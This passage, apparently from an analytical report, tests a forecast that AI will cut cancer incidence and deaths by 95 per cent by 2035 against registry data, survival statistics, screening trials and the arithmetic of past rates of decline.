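NCI's goal had no number, but the country fell so far short that nobody could seriously claim to have met it. A better outcome would have been harder to judge. If the death rate had dropped by 80 per cent by 2015, the American Cancer Society would plainly have met its target. Under von Eschenbach's wording, however, his supporters could have claimed success by pointing to the reduced burden, and his critics could have claimed failure by pointing to the people still dying.

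The Alzheimer's goal came closer to that position, because by 2025 there were drugs that had a small effect. The same could happen to Amodei's forecast. If cancer deaths in 2035 are near today's level, we will hardly need grading rules. If they have fallen by 60 per cent, the verdict will depend on rules that must be written beforehand.

The named data sources were just as useful, because they gave the society early warning and made it hard to redefine the target quietly. When the society missed its target, it published the shortfall and set a new goal with a new baseline. NCI and HHS had no figure to report, and both moved towards promising faster progress.

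### Do past failures make the forecast unlikely?

In 1970 Congress passed resolutions calling for a cure for cancer by 1976, and in the 1980s NCI set a goal of halving cancer mortality by 2000, which it stopped mentioning well before that date, according to The Cancer Letter. These two targets and the four expired ones in the table were all missed.

The six misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because five of them concerned cancer in the same country over overlapping years, which makes them closer to one test than to five. A simple way to estimate odds from a short record, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives the next goal a one in eight chance of success if we count all six misses, or one in four if we count cancer once and Alzheimer's once. Neither estimate deserves much trust, and some of the goals were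 meant to inspire effort rather than to predict anything. The society's evaluators thought the best goals "stretch the limits of what might actually be achieved".

The size of the earlier goals is better evidence against Amodei. The country failed to halve cancer mortality in 25 years. His essay suggested a fall of 95 per cent, and the deadline in the video would require that in less than ten years. Prostate cancer mortality did halve on time, so large falls are possible for a single cancer, but halving it took more than two decades.

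All of this assumes that the next ten years will resemble the past. Amodei argues that they won't, because powerful AI would compress many decades of discovery into a few years. Death rates do sometimes break sharply from their trend. A forecast extrapolated from the early 1990s would have been badly wrong about the US death rate from HIV, which fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997, after combinations of antiretroviral drugs came into use.

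But von Eschenbach made much the same reply in 2003. He compared progress in cancer research to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and told Miller that scientists were already using artificial intelligence to look for signs of early ovarian cancer. He illustrated exponential growth with a penny that doubles every day and passes five million dollars by day 30. CancerNetwork's *Progress With a Purpose*, an article defending his goal, blamed doubts partly on people judging the future by the pace of the 20th century.

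His own figures did not support the comparison. He said that scientists had published about 130,000 papers on cancer by 1971 and almost 1.5 million by 2003, so the total had doubled about every nine years. At that pace, it would have reached about two and a half times its 2003 level by 2015. Knowledge about cancer can also multiply without deaths falling at anything like the same rate.

Amodei could still be right, because an argument can fail in 2003 when the technology is too weak and succeed later when it is stronger. The software von Eschenbach mentioned sorted patterns in proteins, whereas in 2026 Claude found what may be a new mechanism for editing genes. But the earlier failure is a reason to ask for evidence that faster discovery is reaching patients, rather than accept more discoveries as proof.

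The reply is also more convincing for Alzheimer's than for cancer. The Alzheimer's goal failed mainly because nobody had discovered a good enough treatment, even though the National Institutes of Health increased annual funding for research on Alzheimer's and related dementias from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024. If ideas were scarcer than money, AI might supply them, but HHS officials and outside groups told GAO that progress towards a cure is not predictable, so it is hard to say when.

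Much of the shortfall on cancer came from failing to use what doctors already knew. The society's evaluators credited the fall in deaths mainly to tobacco control, earlier detection and better treatment, and called for fuller use of existing prevention as well as new therapies. Faster discovery alone would not lead people to stop smoking, though it might make smoking less deadly.

The American Cancer Society's (2019) next goal is to reduce cancer mortality by 40 per cent between 2015 and 2035, almost the same deadline as Amodei's. The society arrived at that figure by applying the favourable trend among college graduates to the whole population, so it did not need to assume a scientific revolution. A 40 per cent fall by 2035 would therefore be weak evidence, on its own, that AI had changed the course of the disease.

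## Cancer incidence and survival as measures of prevention and cure

Amodei's 95 per cent threshold applies to new cancer cases as well as deaths. Successful prevention should lower incidence, and better treatment should raise survival. But both figures also change when doctors look harder for cancer, so a grader cannot treat a change in either as proof of better prevention or treatment.

### Counting new cases

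A cancer registry collects reports of cancer among the residents of its area from hospitals, pathology laboratories and death certificates. Its staff match reports about the same tumour, record where in the body it began and how far it had spread, and assign it to the year of diagnosis. Someone who develops two unrelated cancers usually counts twice.

The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) projects 2,114,850 new cancer cases in the United States this year. The figure is a model estimate because the registry data end in 2022. It excludes the two most common skin cancers, which rarely kill, and nearly all in situ tumours, which are abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the layer of tissue where they started. The society also expects 60,730 in situ breast tumours and 122,680 in situ melanomas, and including them would raise the total by almost 9 per cent. A 95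 per cent fall can be checked fairly only if the baseline and the final figure include the same kinds of tumour.

Between 2018 and 2022, the age-standardised rate of new cancer cases was 498 per 100,000 men and 436 per 100,000 women. A 95 per cent fall would bring these rates to about 25 and 22. All cancers combined would then be rarer than colorectal cancer alone is today (about 41 per 100,000 men and 31 per 100,000 women).

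Recent trends are nowhere near that. From 2013 to 2022, the incidence of colorectal cancer fell by about 1 per cent a year, while breast cancer in women rose by 1 per cent a year. The society estimates that at least 40 per cent of new cancers in US adults are potentially avoidable, including 19 per cent linked to smoking, 8 per cent to excess weight and 5 per cent to alcohol, so up to 60 per cent of cases might remain even if everyone avoided every known risk. Preventing 95 per cent would require discoveries about what causes the remaining cases, or a way to remove abnormal cells before they turn into cancer.

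The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) publishes the main global estimates. Its *Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026) estimates that 20.6 million people were diagnosed with cancer in 2024, or 19.5 million without the common skin cancers. The American Cancer Society (2026) expects 34 million cases in 2050 from population growth and ageing alone. Freddie Bray of IARC, quoted in UICC's *IARC releases GLOBOCAN 2024*, said that incidence would have to fall by 2 per cent a year to keep the number of cases steady. After nine years at that pace, the rate would be 17 per cent lower, but the number of new patients each year would be the same as now.

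Only one country in three reports high-quality data on new cases, according to UICC, so researchers estimate the number in many of the others. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* (2025), another set of world estimates, estimates new cases partly from deaths. If a country has 1,000 cancer deaths and researchers assume one death for every two new cases, they estimate 2,000 new cases. If a new drug then halves deaths, their estimate will fall to 1,000 unless they change the ratio, even though the drug prevented no cases. Incidence is therefore a much better test of prevention in countries with good registries than for the world as a whole.

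### Rising rates in younger adults

Colorectal cancer incidence is falling overall in the United States, but among people under 50 it rose by 2.9 per cent a year between 2013 and 2022. Breast cancer incidence in women under 50 rose by 1.4 per cent a year, twice as fast as in older women. *Temporal Trends in Six Major Cancers*, which follows US rates up to 2023, found that pancreatic cancer was still increasing in younger adults.

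*Cancer trends in England in younger adults from 2001-2023* (Berrington de Gonzalez, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports 31,385 cancers among people aged 20 to 49 in England in 2023, only about 11 per cent of the adult total. The trend in this age group still matters for a forecast about 2036, because cancer risk rises steeply with age and people now in their forties will then be in their fifties. According to the American Cancer Society, the risk of colorectal cancer has been rising among generations born since 1950.

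Some of the increase in other cancers may come from better detection. *Cancer mortality projections through 2026 among young adults* notes that incidence has risen in recent generations without a rise in mortality, except for colorectal cancer. Better treatment could also explain why mortality has not risen. Deaths from colorectal cancer are rising along with diagnoses, which is strong evidence that more young people really are getting the disease.

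### More diagnoses without more disease

Diagnoses of a cancer can rise sharply without a matching rise in deaths, as happened in South Korea. From 1999 the government offered free or cheap screening for several common cancers, and many clinics added an ultrasound scan of the thyroid, a gland in the neck, for a small fee. By 2011, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was 15 times what it had been in 1993. Doctors diagnosed more than 40,000 people that year, but only 300 to 400 people a year were dying of the disease, a number that had hardly changed in a decade. Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch reported these figures in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014.

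The scans found real cancers, but most would never have harmed the patient, a problem called **overdiagnosis**. At least a third of adults have tiny thyroid cancers, and few of these ever cause symptoms. Doctors usually cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so they treat nearly everyone they diagnose. Most of the Korean patients had their thyroid removed. Among those whose insurance records the researchers examined, 11 per cent were left with damage to the glands that control calcium and 2 per cent with a paralysed vocal cord.

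Conversely, less screening can lower incidence without preventing any cancers. After a group of Korean doctors publicly criticised thyroid screening in 2014, thyroid operations dropped by about a third within a year, and diagnoses also fell sharply. Redefining the disease can have the same effect. In 2016 an international panel decided that one common type of thyroid tumour was so harmless that doctors should no longer call it cancer. Some specialists want to do the same for the mildest prostate cancers, which would remove many cases from the count of the most common cancer in American men.

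Overdiagnosis could make Amodei's forecast look more or less accurate than it is. If AI makes scans cheaper and sharper, incidence may rise sharply even as cancer harms fewer people. If doctors respond by screening less or by renaming harmless tumours, incidence may fall even though just as many tumours develop. Screening can also lower incidence by preventing cancer, because it finds growths that surgeons can remove before they turn malignant. This is one reason colorectal cancer has become less common in older Americans.

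### Why prevention takes decades to show

Most cancers develop slowly. The delay between a cause and the disease, called latency, lasts decades for many cancers. American cigarette smoking peaked in the early 1960s, but lung cancer deaths among men did not peak until about 1990. In 2010 Shinichi Yachida and colleagues reconstructed the history of several pancreatic cancers from their mutations. They estimated that at least ten years passed between the first mutation and the first true cancer cell, and at least five more before the cancer could spread.

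Many of the cancers that doctors will find in 2035 have already begun. A drug that prevented healthy cells from starting to turn cancerous would do little for the people who have these cancers, even if everyone received it in 2030.

Cervical cancer is the best case for prevention, because scientists know that the human papillomavirus (HPV) causes it and have had a vaccine since 2006. Milena Falcaro and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2021 that cervical cancer rates in England were 87 per cent lower among women offered the vaccine at 12 or 13 than among earlier generations. The reduction was 34 per cent for those offered it between 16 and 18, when more of them had already caught the virus. In Scotland, Tim Palmer and colleagues (2024) found no cases among women fully vaccinated at 12 or 13, though the oldest of these women were only in their mid-twenties.

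A country could eliminate cervical cancer by the World Health Organization's definition and still be far from Amodei's figure of a 95 per cent fall. The WHO threshold, set in 2020, is fewer than 4 new cases per 100,000 women a year. The US rate, adjusted for women who have had hysterectomies, is 9.7, and ranges from 5.7 in Massachusetts to 14.7 in Arkansas. Getting to 4 would take a fall of about 59 per cent, while a 95 per cent fall would bring the rate down to 0.5. The comparison is rough because the WHO threshold uses a different age mix from the US figures.

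Vaccination alone will not achieve a 95 per cent fall in cervical cancer incidence by 2035. The American Cancer Society puts a woman's chance of developing cervical cancer at 1 in 343 before 50 and 1 in 156 over her lifetime, so less than half of the risk comes before 50. Women who are over 50 in 2035 were already adults when the vaccine appeared, and few of them were vaccinated before they could have been infected. Even if every American woman under 50 in 2035 had the same 87 per cent protection as the English girls, incidence would be only about 40 per cent lower than if nobody had been vaccinated.

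Australia may do better. In 2019 Michaela Hall and colleagues predicted that its cervical cancer incidence would fall below the WHO's elimination threshold by about 2028, with a range of 2021 to 2035. Australia began vaccinating early, in 2007, and it also has good screening, which lets doctors remove abnormal cells in women too old to benefit from the vaccine. A supporter of Amodei could reasonably hope that AI will find similar ways to stop other cancers late in their development. Such prevention could reduce incidence within a few years, but for most cancers nobody has a method that works nearly as well.

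### Survival and the cure fraction

If a 75-year-old with prostate cancer dies of a heart attack, his death still lowers the survival rate for cancer patients. **Relative survival** corrects for this by dividing the patients' survival by that of similar people without the disease. If 54 per cent of patients are alive after five years, compared with 90 per cent of similar people, relative survival is 60 per cent.

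Relative survival of 60 per cent could mean that 60 per cent of patients are cured, or that none are and many will die in the sixth year. Statisticians separate these possibilities by assuming that the patients are a mixture of two groups:

S(t) = S*(t)[π + (1 − π)S_u(t)]

Here t is the time since diagnosis, S(t) is the share of patients still alive at that time, and S*(t) is the share of similar people without the disease who would still be alive. The **cure fraction**, π, is the share of patients whose risk of death returns to that of the general population, leaving 1 − π uncured. S_u(t) is the share of uncured patients who would still be alive at time t if only their cancer could kill them. Over time, S_u(t) falls towards zero, so relative survival levels off at π.

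Suppose treatment A cures 50 per cent of patients but does little for the rest, a fifth of whom survive their cancer for five years. Treatment B cures 20 per cent but slows the disease in the others, half of whom survive it for five years. Five-year relative survival is 60 per cent with both treatments (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 for A and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 for B). If uncured patients continue to die of their cancer at a steady rate, ten-year relative survival is 52 per cent with A and 40 per cent with B.

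| Years since diagnosis | Relative survival, treatment A | Relative survival, treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 90% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 52% | 40% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |

Treatment B looks better after one year, although it cures far fewer people. Anyone judging the two treatments on three or four years of results would pick the wrong one. The same mistake could affect a judgment of the forecast in 2036, when any drug approved after 2032 will have less than five years of results in ordinary patients.

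The model is an approximation, and it works badly for cancers that can return after decades, because the curve may not level off during follow-up. In breast cancer, for example, relative survival is 92 per cent after five years and 86 per cent after ten, so the disease is still killing people after the first five years. The model also leaves out the lasting harm that treatment can do. According to the American Cancer Society, survivors of childhood cancer have nearly twice the burden of chronic illness of other people by the age of 50.

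### Which cancers doctors can already cure

Five-year relative survival for all cancers combined has reached 70 per cent in the United States, up from 49 per cent in the mid-1970s. Survival varies greatly by type of cancer and by stage. In the table, "local" means the cancer is confined to the organ where it began, and "distant" means it has spread to other parts of the body.

| Cancer | Diagnosed 1975–77 | Diagnosed 2015–21 | Local, 2015–21 | Distant, 2015–21 |
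|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 68% | 98% | over 99% | 38% |
| Melanoma | 82% | 95% | over 99% | 35% |
| Breast (women) | 75% | 92% | over 99% | 33% |
| Colorectal | 50% | 65% | 91% | 15% |
| Lung | 12% | 28% | 65% | 10% |
| Liver | 3% | 22% | 38% | 3% |
| Pancreas | 3% | 13% | 44% | 3% |

Doctors can already cure most patients with testicular cancer, Hodgkin lymphoma or childhood acute lymphocytic leukaemia, for which five-year survival is 95, 89 and 92 per cent respectively. They also cure most people whose breast cancer, colorectal cancer or melanoma they find early. They cannot cure most patients with cancer of the pancreas, liver, oesophagus or lung. Survival can also differ greatly by age for the same disease. Only 49 per cent of adults with acute lymphocytic leukaemia survive for five years.

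In the mixture model, relative survival includes both cured patients and uncured patients who are still alive, so five-year relative survival sets an upper limit on the cure fraction. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) reports five-year relative survival of 35 per cent for patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, up from 17 per cent in the mid-1990s. Today's treatments therefore cure at most about a third of these patients, and probably far fewer. The "curable" reading of Amodei's forecast requires cures for most patients even after the disease has spread, so it cannot be right until five-year survival for these patients passes 50 per cent.

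Five-year survival can pass 50 per cent without a cure. For myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, it rose from 32 to 62 per cent over the same period, but the disease still comes back in most patients. Treatment increasingly controls myeloma, and patients live for years on one therapy after another.

### Living longer or knowing earlier

Earlier diagnosis can raise five-year survival rates even when patients live no longer, an effect epidemiologists call **lead-time bias**. Suppose a man's lung cancer starts to make him cough in March 2032, doctors diagnose it that month, and he dies in March 2034. If a blood test had found the same cancer in March 2028 but treatment had made no difference, he would still have died in March 2034. He would count as a five-year survivor because he lived for six years after his diagnosis, but he would have spent four more years knowing that he had cancer.

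Overdiagnosis inflates survival rates even more. If 1,000 people have a dangerous cancer and 400 of them are alive after five years, the five-year survival rate is 40 per cent. If screening then finds another 1,000 people with harmless tumours, 1,400 of the 2,000 patients will be alive after five years. The survival rate rises to 70 per cent, although the same 600 people die.

In *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?* (2000), Gilbert Welch, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin compared changes in survival, mortality and incidence for the 20 most common solid tumours in the United States between 1950 and 1995. Five-year survival improved for all 20, from 3 percentage points for pancreatic cancer to 50 for prostate cancer, but mortality fell for only 12 and rose for eight. The correlation between the change in survival and the change in mortality was zero. Survival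 tended to improve most for the cancers whose incidence had risen most, as we would expect if doctors were finding more tumours early or finding more that would never have caused harm.

Comparing patients at the same stage only partly solves the problem, because better scans can change the stage a patient is assigned. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with limited spread survive for five years, and 10 of 100 with distant spread do. A better scanner then finds tiny distant tumours in 20 of the first group, six of whom will survive. Moving those 20 to the second group raises survival from 60 to 68 per cent in the first group (54 of 80) and from 10 to 13 per cent in the second (16 of 120), even though the same 70 people survive.

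Still, much of the recent progress is probably real. Five-year survival with metastatic melanoma (melanoma that has spread) rose from 16 to 35 per cent after new immune treatments arrived, and randomised trials have shown that these treatments help patients live longer. Randomised trials avoid lead-time bias because they measure survival from the same point in both groups. National survival statistics lack this safeguard, which is why the American Cancer Society considers mortality the best measure of progress.

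### Blood tests for many cancers

Early detection looks like a promising way to cure more patients, since those with local cancers do much better, though even local pancreatic cancer has a five-year survival of only 44 per cent. The largest test of this idea so far is NHS-Galleri, a trial of a blood test made by the American company Grail. The blood test looks for chemical patterns on fragments of DNA that tumours release into the blood, and can pick up signs of more than 50 types of cancer.

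About 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77 took part in the NHS-Galleri trial in England, according to Gibbs (2026), in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*. All gave three blood samples over two years and could still have ordinary screening, but researchers ran the Galleri test only for a randomly chosen half. They hoped the test would reduce diagnoses at stages 3 and 4, the two most advanced, by 20 per cent across 12 types of cancer that are often found late. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) reports that the rate was 3 per cent higher in the tested group. The margin of error ran from 8 per cent lower to 14 per cent higher, so the result is hard to reconcile with a reduction close to 20 per cent.

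Other results were more encouraging. NHS-Galleri's *Did the test help find cancer early?* reports 14 per cent fewer stage 4 cancers in the tested group and 16 per cent more at stages 1 and 2. The University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers* reports that stage 4 diagnoses were at least 20 per cent lower in the second and third rounds, perhaps because the first round found cancers that had been growing unnoticed for years. The test may also have caught some cancers at stage 3 that would otherwise have reached stage 4, which would help patients but leave the combined total for the two stages unchanged. But Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, notes that the overall fall in stage 4 cancers was not statistically significant.

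The tested group also had more cancers diagnosed, 3,637 against 3,400, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. If the test merely found those 237 extra cancers sooner, the other group's total should catch up as its members develop symptoms. If the gap never closes, many of the extra cases were probably overdiagnosed. Either way, introducing such a test nationwide would at first raise incidence.

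Gibbs reports that the test was positive for only about a third of the people who had cancer, though it gave a false alarm to fewer than 0.5 per cent of those who did not. In September 2026, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 7–2 that its benefits outweighed its risks, but they objected to the term "early detection", according to ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026). GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) reports that they split 6–4 on whether it was effective. An editorial quoted by Levin-Scherz gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for screening whole populations.

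Nobody yet knows whether the test saves lives. Before the results came out, *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* modelled the trial and estimated that screening would reduce late-stage cancers by 6 to 23 per cent and five-year cancer mortality by 6 to 9 per cent. The actual results for late-stage cancers were near or below the bottom of the estimated range. Even a 9 per cent reduction in mortality would be far short of a 95 per cent fall.

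Later tests may do better, and AI could help to design them. The trial's researchers are collecting another 12 months of data. On 4 November 2026, the British government announced a new trial of cancer blood tests involving tens of thousands of patients (Department of Health and Social Care, *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier*, 2026). But finding cancers earlier will produce more cures only if treatments work better at that earlier stage.

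### What survival figures can show by 2036

Nobody can know before 2041 how many of the people diagnosed in 2036 will survive for five years. When Amodei's deadline arrives, the most recent patients with a full five years of follow-up will be those diagnosed in 2031. If powerful AI produces its best treatments in 2034, these patients will have spent most of those years without them.

Statisticians can get a more up-to-date answer from a **period estimate**, which is calculated much like life expectancy. To estimate five-year survival for 2035, they would take the share of newly diagnosed patients who survive their first year under that year's conditions, the share of surviving patients diagnosed a year earlier who survive their second year, and so on up to the fifth. Multiplying the five shares gives the five-year survival expected if conditions stayed as they were in 2035.

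Suppose that patients diagnosed in 2030 have an 80 per cent chance of surviving their first year, and that those still alive have chances of 88, 92, 95 and 96 per cent of surviving each of the next four. Their five-year survival is the product of these chances, 59 per cent. In 2035 a new drug halves the risk of death for every patient, however long ago the diagnosis was. The five chances rise to 90, 94, 96, 97.5 and 98 per cent, and the period estimate rises to 78 per cent. The figure for patients diagnosed in 2030 would still be 59 per cent.

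The method is less useful if the drug works only when patients take it soon after diagnosis. In that case only the first-year figure would improve by 2035, and the estimate would rise to just 66 per cent, even if the newest patients went on to do much better. The method can also be too optimistic if the drug delays death by two years for everyone who takes it but cures nobody, because deaths would drop sharply in 2035 and return in 2037, after the deadline. A period estimate also does not remove lead-time bias, because it still measures survival from diagnosis.

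## Cancer death rates and the arithmetic of a 95% fall

Death rates avoid many of the problems with survival figures because they do not depend on the date of diagnosis. Neither lead-time bias nor overdiagnosis changes the number of people who die. Mortality is therefore the better test of whether cancer is killing fewer people, although it could fall even if no cases were prevented.

### From a death certificate to a death rate

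When someone dies in the United States, a doctor, medical examiner or coroner records on the death certificate the chain of conditions that led to the death. The National Center for Health Statistics compiles the certificates from every state and classifies each death by its **underlying cause**, the disease or injury that started the chain. If a woman's breast cancer spreads to her lungs and she then dies of pneumonia, her death counts as a breast cancer death. If she dies in a car crash during her treatment, it counts as an accidental death.

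Doctors make mistakes on death certificates. They sometimes record a bowel cancer that has spread to the liver as liver cancer, which distorts the figures for both diseases but not the total for all cancers. They may also blame cancer too readily when a frail patient had several illnesses, especially if screening had found a tumour. Conversely, if chemotherapy damages a patient's heart and it fails years later, the death may be counted under heart disease. Such errors could hide or exaggerate a small change, but they are very unlikely to produce a 95 per cent fall.

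US statisticians standardise the rate for age by applying each year's death rates to the age mix of the American population in 2000. About 182 of every 100,000 Americans died of cancer in 2024, but the age-standardised rate was only 139.4, because the country was younger in 2000. International studies often use an even younger age mix, which gives lower rates, so a grader has to take the baseline and the final figure from the same series.

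The population estimates also need checking. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports that the death rate from all causes fell by 4.6 per cent in 2025, even though the number of deaths rose. It advises caution in comparing 2025 with 2024 because the Census Bureau had changed how it estimates the population. It also notes that final figures usually come out about 11 months after the year ends, so the final death rate for 2035 will probably appear a few weeks after Amodei's deadline, though provisional figures should be available in the summer of 2036.

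### More deaths at a lower rate

Cancer killed 619,876 Americans in 2024, 6,524 more than in 2023 (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Mortality in the United States, 2024*). The age-standardised rate nevertheless fell by 1.7 per cent, from 141.8 to 139.4 per 100,000. The provisional count for 2025 is 622,832, and the American Cancer Society projects 626,140 deaths for 2026. The large generation born after the Second World War is reaching the ages at which cancer kills most often. The paper's figures for deaths and death rates imply that the number of Americans aged 75 to 84 grew by about 5 per cent in 2024 alone.

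Success against other diseases would further increase the number of cancer deaths. Better treatment for heart disease, which Amodei's essay also predicted, would let more people live long enough to develop cancer. That would hardly change the risk of dying of cancer at any given age, so the age-standardised rate is the fairer measure.

The choice between counts and rates matters most if progress is modest. Suppose that population growth and ageing alone would raise cancer deaths by 20 per cent by 2035. A 15 per cent fall in the rate would then leave 2 per cent more deaths than today, so people could accurately cite the rate as evidence of progress or the count as evidence against it. A 95 per cent fall in the rate would mean 94 per cent fewer deaths, so the two measures would nearly agree.

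The US cancer death rate has fallen by 34 per cent since its peak in 1991. *Cancer statistics, 2026* estimates that another 4.8 million Americans would have died of cancer by 2023 if the rates at each age had stayed at their peak. It attributes the decline mainly to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The share of adults who smoke dropped from 42 per cent in 1964 to 11 per cent in 2023, and lung cancer mortality among men is 62 per cent below its 1990 peak. Treatment did more for breast cancer, where mortality has fallen by 44 per cent since 1989. Researchers attribute about three quarters of that fall to better treatment and the rest to screening.

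Amodei expects AI to help mainly through new discoveries, so the contribution of treatment is the most relevant part of this history to his forecast. That contribution has been growing from a low level. *Cancer statistics, 2026* cites an estimate that better survival at each stage of the disease prevented nearly 174,000 deaths between 2010 and 2019. Nearly six million Americans died of cancer in that decade, so the improvement lowered the total by about 3 per cent.

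*The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* estimates that cancer killed 10.4 million people worldwide in 2023 and forecasts 18.6 million deaths in 2050, about 75 per cent more than in 2024. It also forecasts that the age-standardised death rate will fall by 5.6 per cent over those 26 years, with a range from a 12.8 per cent fall to a 4.6 per cent rise. Some countries are doing much better. In *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) examined 47 countries with good data and found 16 in which the risk of dying of cancer between the ages of 30 and 70 fell by more than 15.5 per cent from 2015 to 2022, or at least 2.4 per cent a year.

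*The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects 30.7 million cancer deaths in the United States between 2030 and 2064, an average of about 877,000 a year. It assumes that the death rate at each age stays at its 2023 level, so the projection shows the effect of ageing and population growth without any further progress against cancer.

These projections are useful as a baseline, but they are not evidence that Amodei is wrong, because none of them allows for a sudden jump in the pace of discovery. If the US cancer death rate keeps falling by 1.5 per cent a year, as it has on average since 2001, it will be about 118 per 100,000 in 2035. A 95 per cent fall from the 2024 level would bring it to 7 per 100,000.

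### The pace that 95 per cent requires

If a death rate falls by the same fraction r every year, the share of it that remains after n years is

(1 − r)ⁿ

Amodei's essay put the recent decline in cancer death rates at about 2 per cent a year. At that pace, the rate would fall by 18 per cent in ten years, to 82 per cent of today's level (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). A 95 per cent fall would take about 148 years (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98).

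For the cancer death rate to fall 95 per cent in the ten years from 2025 to 2035, it would have to fall 26 per cent a year (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). If the rate stays flat until 2030, it would have to fall 45 per cent a year over the remaining five years. Halving the rate in ten years, instead of the 25 in the Cancer Moonshot's goal, would take a fall of 6.7 per cent a year.

| Annual fall | Where the figure comes from | Fall after ten years | Years to a 95% fall |
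|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | US, all cancers, since 2001 | 14% | 198 |
| 2% | Amodei's essay | 18% | 148 |
| 4.5% | South Korean men, all cancers, predicted to 2026 | 37% | 65 |
| 4.7% | US men, lung cancer, 2013–2023 | 38% | 62 |
| 5.9% | US, melanoma, 2013–2017 | 46% | 49 |
| 6.7% | Needed to halve the rate in ten years | 50% | 43 |
| 26% | Needed for a 95% fall in ten years | 95% | 10 |

Melanoma is the clearest recent case of new drugs lowering a national death rate. Melanoma mortality had been flat for two decades when the first immune treatment for advanced cases arrived in 2011. It fell by nearly 6 per cent a year between 2013 and 2017, or about 22 per cent in total, and then by 1.2 per cent a year. A likely explanation for the slowdown is that a new drug keeps lowering the death rate only until it has reached the patients it can help, and another fast fall then requires another new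 drug. To meet the 95 per cent threshold by 2035, the death rate for all cancers combined would have to fall more than four times as fast as the melanoma rate did from 2013 to 2017, and for longer.

The fall in lung cancer mortality lasted longer. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* reports a fall of 4.4 per cent a year among American men from 2012 to 2024, close to the figure in the table. But much of it came from people quitting smoking decades ago or never starting. The South Korean figure is more impressive in one respect, because it covers every cancer. *Cancer mortality predictions for 2026 in selected Asian countries and Australia* predicts that the rate in South Korea will be 20.5 per cent lower among men in 2026 than in 2020–2022, and 10.2 per cent lower among women.

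Progress against chronic myeloid leukaemia comes closest to what Amodei forecasts. Five-year relative survival rose from 22 per cent in the mid-1970s to 70 per cent for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, and most patients can now expect to live nearly as long as anyone else. The drugs responsible block a single abnormal protein that drives the disease in almost every patient. Few common cancers have a single target like this. AI might find several targets in each of the others, but for his forecast to come true, it would have to do so for nearly all the cancers that kill many people.

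The essay allowed for "an assortment of rare, difficult malignancies" to persist, but after a 95 per cent fall they could cause only about 31,300 American deaths a year, 5 per cent of the total projected for 2026. Liver cancer alone is projected to cause 30,980. If it kept killing that many people, doctors would have to prevent practically every other cancer death to reach 95 per cent. Pancreatic cancer is projected to cause 52,740 deaths, so if that number held steady and every other cancer death were prevented, the total would fall by only 92 per cent.

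### The claim about this century

Amodei used the 2 per cent figure to argue that medicine was already "on track to eliminate most cancer in the 21st century" without AI. If the death rate fell by 2 per cent a year from 2025 to 2100, it would end up 78 per cent lower. At the measured pace of 1.5 per cent, it would be 68 per cent lower. Both falls count as "most" because they are more than half, but they are not close to 95 per cent.

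A 95 per cent fall would come sooner if the rate dropped by the same number of deaths per 100,000 each year instead of the same percentage. Philipson and colleagues put the 1991 peak at about 215 per 100,000, so the rate has since dropped by about 2.3 a year. At that pace, it would be 95 per cent below the 2024 level by about 2082. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, extended past progress in a similar way and estimated that cancer patients would have a normal life expectancy in about 44 years.

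The American Cancer Society's statisticians describe the decline in cancer death rates since 2001 as a steady annual percentage, but over two decades a straight line looks much the same. Extending the straight line gives a more optimistic forecast, because it assumes that progress won't slow when only the hardest-to-treat cancers remain.

Amodei expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. If each year of progress cuts cancer mortality by 2 per cent, 50 years would produce a fall of 64 per cent and 100 years a fall of 87 per cent. His figure of 95 per cent would take 148 years at that pace. Progress may not keep to a steady percentage, or AI might compress more than a century of it, but the existing trend he appeals to doesn't support either possibility.

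The trend he cites also covers only deaths. US cancer incidence rose by about 0.2 per cent a year between 2012 and 2022. Part of that rise is probably due to better detection, but nothing in the figures suggests that new cases are on course to disappear.

### Fewer cases or fewer deaths per case

Mortality depends on how many people develop cancer and how many of them it kills. If both have been stable for some time, then approximately

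deaths per year = new cases per year × share of patients who die of their cancer

The American Cancer Society projects that cancer deaths in 2026 will equal 29.6 per cent of new cases. Total deaths are the number of new cases multiplied by this share, so a 95 per cent fall in deaths means cutting that product to a twentieth of its present size. If prevention and treatment contributed equally, new cases and the share would each have to fall by about 78 per cent, to 22.4 per cent (√0.05) of their present size.

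| | New cases | Share who die | Deaths | Fall in deaths | Fall in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2,114,850 | 29.6% | 626,140 | – | – |
| Better treatment only | 2,114,850 | 1.5% | 31,300 | 95% | 0% |
| Treatment and prevention equally | 473,000 | 6.6% | 31,300 | 95% | 78% |
| Prevention only | 105,700 | 29.6% | 31,300 | 95% | 95% |

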